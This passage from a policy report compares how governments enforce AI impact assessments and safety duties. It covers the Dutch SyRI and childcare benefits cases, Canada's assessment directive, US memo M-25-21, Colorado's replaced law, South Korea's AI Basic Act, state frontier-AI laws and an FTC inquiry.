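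The secrecy of the model counted against the government. A claimant disputing a single benefit decision usually cannot prove that a model is faulty without seeing it. Here the state had to justify an intrusion on everyone's privacy, and it could not do so with a model that the court was unable to examine. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended, but the judgment compensated nobody. The case also depended on Dutch rules that let organisations sue the state in the public interest.

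### The childcare benefits affair

The parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair did have individual decisions to challenge, and many challenged them and lost. The tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked the claims later. For more than a decade it treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded back a whole year's benefit or more. Debts of tens of thousands of euros were common, and families lost homes, jobs and relationships.

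Software was one cause among several. From 2013 the tax office used a model that scored applications for the risk of error and counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no information about why the model had given those applications high scores. Other parents came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childcare agency. The harshest part, the demand for full repayment, came from how officials and judges read the law.

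The highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019 and later apologised. For years, the parents had a formal remedy that did not help them, which is a reason to doubt the preamble's confidence in existing remedies. An explanation of the score would have helped some of them see why officials had singled them out, but it would not have cancelled the debts while judges thought the law required them. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

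A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the tax office was stopping payments to many clients of the same childcare agency. The national ombudsman investigated and in 2017 called for compensation for about 230 families. A legal adviser inside the tax office had warned her superiors in a memo that year that the office was acting wrongly, but they did not act on it. From 2018, reporters at RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings in *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

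Parliament and the government then created a scheme that offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many debts. Parents who had lost more could apply for more. (The data protection authority also fined the tax office €2.75 million, but none of that went to the parents.) Almost 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 the scheme had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims, up from 35,000 in earlier counts. Officials had to reconstruct each family's losses from old and incomplete files, and in 2025 some parents were still waiting for a decision on harm that began more than ten years earlier.

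## How do other jurisdictions enforce the duty to assess?

Few governments outside the EU impose serious consequences for a missing or poor impact assessment. Canada requires federal departments to publish their assessments but does not fine those that don't. South Korea only asks companies to make an effort to assess, and Colorado repealed its duty to assess before it took effect. The main exception is the US federal government, which ordered its agencies to stop using any high-impact AI that did not have the required safeguards by April 2026. Some agencies withdrew systems, and others decided that theirs were not high-impact.

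### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments that use software to make or support decisions affecting people's rights or interests. Before putting such a system into production, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment. It must then apply the safeguards the result requires, publish the result, and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

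The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The score places the system on one of four levels. Software may decide without a person on the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision on the upper two. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) does not tie safeguards to the level of risk in this way.

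Departments score their own systems, and a lower score means less work. A department can avoid a firm safeguard by describing enough softer ones. Suppose a system gets 55 per cent of the possible risk points, which puts it on level three because it is above 50 per cent. If the department's answers also earn at least 80 per cent of the points for protective measures, the tool reduces the risk score by 15 per cent. The score falls to about 47, and the system drops to level two, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision.

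Outside experts must review the riskier systems, and they could catch a risk score that is too low. But a Government of Canada (2025) guide to these reviews is addressed to "departments commissioning a peer review", so the department chooses its reviewer, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. Accountability inside departments is clearer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) made a senior official, normally an assistant deputy minister, responsible for approving the assessment as well as completing and publishing it.

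Early compliance was poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) records that by August 2024 the tool's users included the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the federal police. But in April 2024 the government's portal still held only 18 assessments, while Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, had counted nearly 300 automated tools in federal use.

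That comparison overstates the shortfall, since many of those tools make no decisions about people and others are older than the directive. Without a count of the systems that should have an assessment, Canadians can't tell how many assessments are missing, and the same is true of New York's hiring audits.

The directive is an internal government policy, so a department that ignores it risks administrative measures from the Treasury Board. When asked about the low number of assessments, the Treasury Board replied that institutions were responsible for publishing their own.

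### A deadline for American agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, trained staff and a way to appeal. Agencies must "safely discontinue" AI that does not comply unless they obtain a waiver (quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*).

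The deadline was 3 April 2026. Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* contacted 28 agencies and compared their replies with the inventories of AI that agencies have to publish:

| Agency | What it had done soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems; retired four others or moved them back to development |
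| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact system; said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, though its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one system; listed no established appeal process for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems as not high-impact |
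| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system; had not met all the requirements for another |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not published an updated inventory |

The departments in the last row include some whose AI can do the most harm. Homeland Security's agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by photographing their faces. A budget dispute had partly shut down the department for more than 50 days, but agencies had known the deadline for a year, and most of the safeguards carried over from a Biden-era memorandum of March 2024.

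An agency can waive a safeguard if, for instance, it would seriously impede a critical operation. FedScoop found that few agencies had used a waiver. In the one case it describes, the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

Reclassifying a system is the easier way to avoid the requirements. It may be done in good faith, since one of the Department of Energy's two systems was Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, which people mostly use for routine work. But agencies classify their own systems, and a lower classification saves them the work of complying. OMB could reduce this incentive by requiring agencies to publish their reasons for each downgrade.

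A completed inventory field is also weak evidence of an assessment's quality. Veterans Affairs runs 90 high-impact systems, some of which help doctors read colonoscopies and breast exams. Readers of the inventory can check that the department reported an assessment for each system, but not whether the assessment was good.

### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado tried to give deployers of high-risk AI a legal incentive to assess its impact. Its act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required them to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A court would presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if the deployer had assessed the system's impact and met its other duties under the act. The attorney general, the only person who could enforce the act, could rebut the presumption with evidence.

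Suppose a lender's software rejected Black applicants unusually often. If the lender had done a sound assessment and met its other duties, the attorney general would have had to show that its precautions were careless. Without an assessment, the lender would have lost that advantage and also broken a separate duty. A bland assessment carried some risk too, because the attorney general could demand the document and judge it.

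This design rewards organisations for assessing, whereas most laws only threaten to punish those that don't. It could also have protected companies that kept good records but used unfair software, as happened when American judges began to treat personnel offices and training courses as signs of equal treatment. Colorado won't show whether it would have, because legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for an association of privacy professionals, describes the old act as "never implemented".

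The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027:

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| Special duty of care | Yes, with the presumption | None, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Deployer discovers discrimination | It must tell the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
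| Records | Assessments, for three years after the last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Person who is refused | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |

The new law shifts the effort from forecasting harm to responding to people who have been harmed. It is stricter than the EU's AI Act in what it requires of the reviewer, who must look at the underlying evidence, have the power to change the decision, and not "default to the system output". An official who confirms nearly every flag would not meet that requirement. However, the law might not protect a benefit claimant flagged as a possible fraudster, because it excludes some technologies used for fraud prevention.

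Enforcement looks limited. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take one employee two days a week. Until 2030, a company that did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly gets 60 days to fix a breach if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. It can therefore wait until someone catches it and still pay nothing. After that, the state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People affected cannot sue under the new law itself.

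In October the attorney general's office published draft rules and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect. That is a fair complaint for companies that want to plan ahead, but the delay would leave applicants without the explanations for a further year.

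Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce it, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the case could also delay the new law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

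California's privacy rules on automated decisions begin to apply the same day, but only to systems that replace human judgement. A system falls outside the rules if a reviewer understands its output, weighs other information and can change the result. Companies therefore have a reason to employ a capable reviewer, or to claim that they have one. Colorado's law also covers software that only influences a person's decision.

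### South Korea's light touch

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies that supply "high-impact" AI in fields such as lending, recruitment and medicine. A company must check before launch whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm (이, 2026, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*). Suppliers of high-impact AI must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain its results.

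The duty to assess is weaker. Under Article 35, the supplier must "make efforts" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand, and public bodies should give preference to assessed products. A supplier that skips the assessment has probably broken no enforceable rule, but it may lose a government contract. That could matter more than a small fine to the company that makes the invented city's fraud detector, because all its customers are public bodies. The preference would have little effect on a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system.

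South Korea's fines are very small, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300), less than half of Germany's €50,000 for a missing FRIA. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the ministry first orders a company to correct a breach and fines it only if it ignores the order. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists further grounds for fines, including refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a representative in the country.

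The ministry is generally deferring even these fines, along with investigations, for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government says companies need time to learn the new rules. That is a reasonable argument for delaying fines, but delaying investigations is harder to justify because they would show the ministry which rules companies find unclear.

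Companies find their duties under South Korea's AI Basic Act unclear. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) covers a talk in Seoul in November by the lawyer Kang Ji-won, who said that it remains uncertain who owes which duties. Kang also criticised the lack of procedures for deciding who is responsible, and for helping victims, when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

### Safety frameworks for frontier developers

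Three American states instead require frontier developers to publish a safety framework setting out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The framework is broader than an impact assessment because it covers the company's conduct across all its models. The state can penalise a company that doesn't follow its published framework.

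California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state's emergency services office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but cannot use the law to keep a model off the market.

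New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million, give them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Even for the smallest company above that threshold, the maximum first fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, or less than a day's sales. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum for the same company would be at least 3 per cent. A developer that gained a week's lead over a competitor by skipping a test would probably earn more from that lead than it would lose to New York's fine.

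Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. In California, the public mostly has to trust a company's claim that it followed its framework, unless an employee speaks up or the attorney general investigates. An Illinois auditor could check that claim, although a company with a weak framework would still pass easily.

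The Hugging Face break-in is the only real test of a state reporting rule so far, and California officials say it fell below the state's threshold. SB 53 largely defines a critical incident by death, injury or a clear increase in catastrophic risk, and a break-in at another company need not involve any of these. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference because the law did not cover the incident.

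### Consumer law as a fallback

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can question AI developers without an AI-specific law because it can investigate any unfair or deceptive business practice. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies in an inquiry that began in the summer. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

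Published safety frameworks could help the agency. If a company tells the public that it tests every model for hacking ability in a sealed environment, but the environment is connected to the internet, investigators can ask whether the statement deceived customers. This risk also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. State laws that require a framework limit how far companies can do this, but let them decide most of what the framework contains.

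Consumer law is poorly suited to some AI harms. The FTC would have to connect a break-in at Hugging Face to a false promise or an injury to consumers, since Hugging Face was not a consumer whom OpenAI had misled. The agency usually cannot impose a fine for a first breach of the general ban. It can obtain an order, as it did against Rite Aid over facial recognition, and seek penalties if the company later violates that order. By early December the FTC had announced no findings against either developer.

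### What the record supports

The table sets the regimes side by side:

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who checks | If the work is missing, poor or ignored | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A federal system that makes or supports decisions about people | The department; outside reviewers it commissions for riskier systems | Administrative measures, no fine | 18 assessments published by April 2024, against nearly 300 known tools |
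| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI in a federal agency | The agency, which reports to OMB | The agency must stop using the system | Some systems withdrawn, others reclassified; five departments without updated inventories |
| Colorado, 2024 act | High-risk AI in important decisions | Attorney general, on request | Loss of the presumption; penalties | Repealed before it began |
| Colorado, 2026 act | AI that materially influences such decisions (no assessment) | Attorney general | 60 days to fix most breaches, then penalties | Begins January 2027 |
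| South Korea | Supply of high-impact AI | Science ministry | Possible loss of public contracts; small fines for other breaches | Most investigations and fines deferred |
| California SB 53 | Development of frontier models | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Hugging Face breach judged below the reporting threshold |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, above $500 million in revenue | State authorities | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Begins January 2027 |
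| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Audit findings that others can act on | Begins January 2027 |
| FTC inquiry | Suspected unfair or deceptive conduct | FTC | An order, then penalties for violating it | Documents and testimony demanded |

Of these differences, only the one between a duty to publish and a duty to stop using a system has much evidence behind it. Canadian departments left most known tools without a published assessment for years. In the United States, agencies stopped using at least five high-impact systems around the deadline and reclassified at least three. These numbers are small and come from the agencies' own reports, and the agencies may have been about to retire some of the systems anyway. The evidence still suggests that officials pay attention when they may lose a system, and that they focus partly on how to classify it.

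The frontier laws and the Korean act are too new to show whether larger fines or shorter deadlines change what companies do. Colorado may supply some figures, because its attorney general must tell legislators each January how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to fix a breach in time. Only two of these reports are due, in 2028 and 2029, because the clause that requires them expires at the start of 2030.
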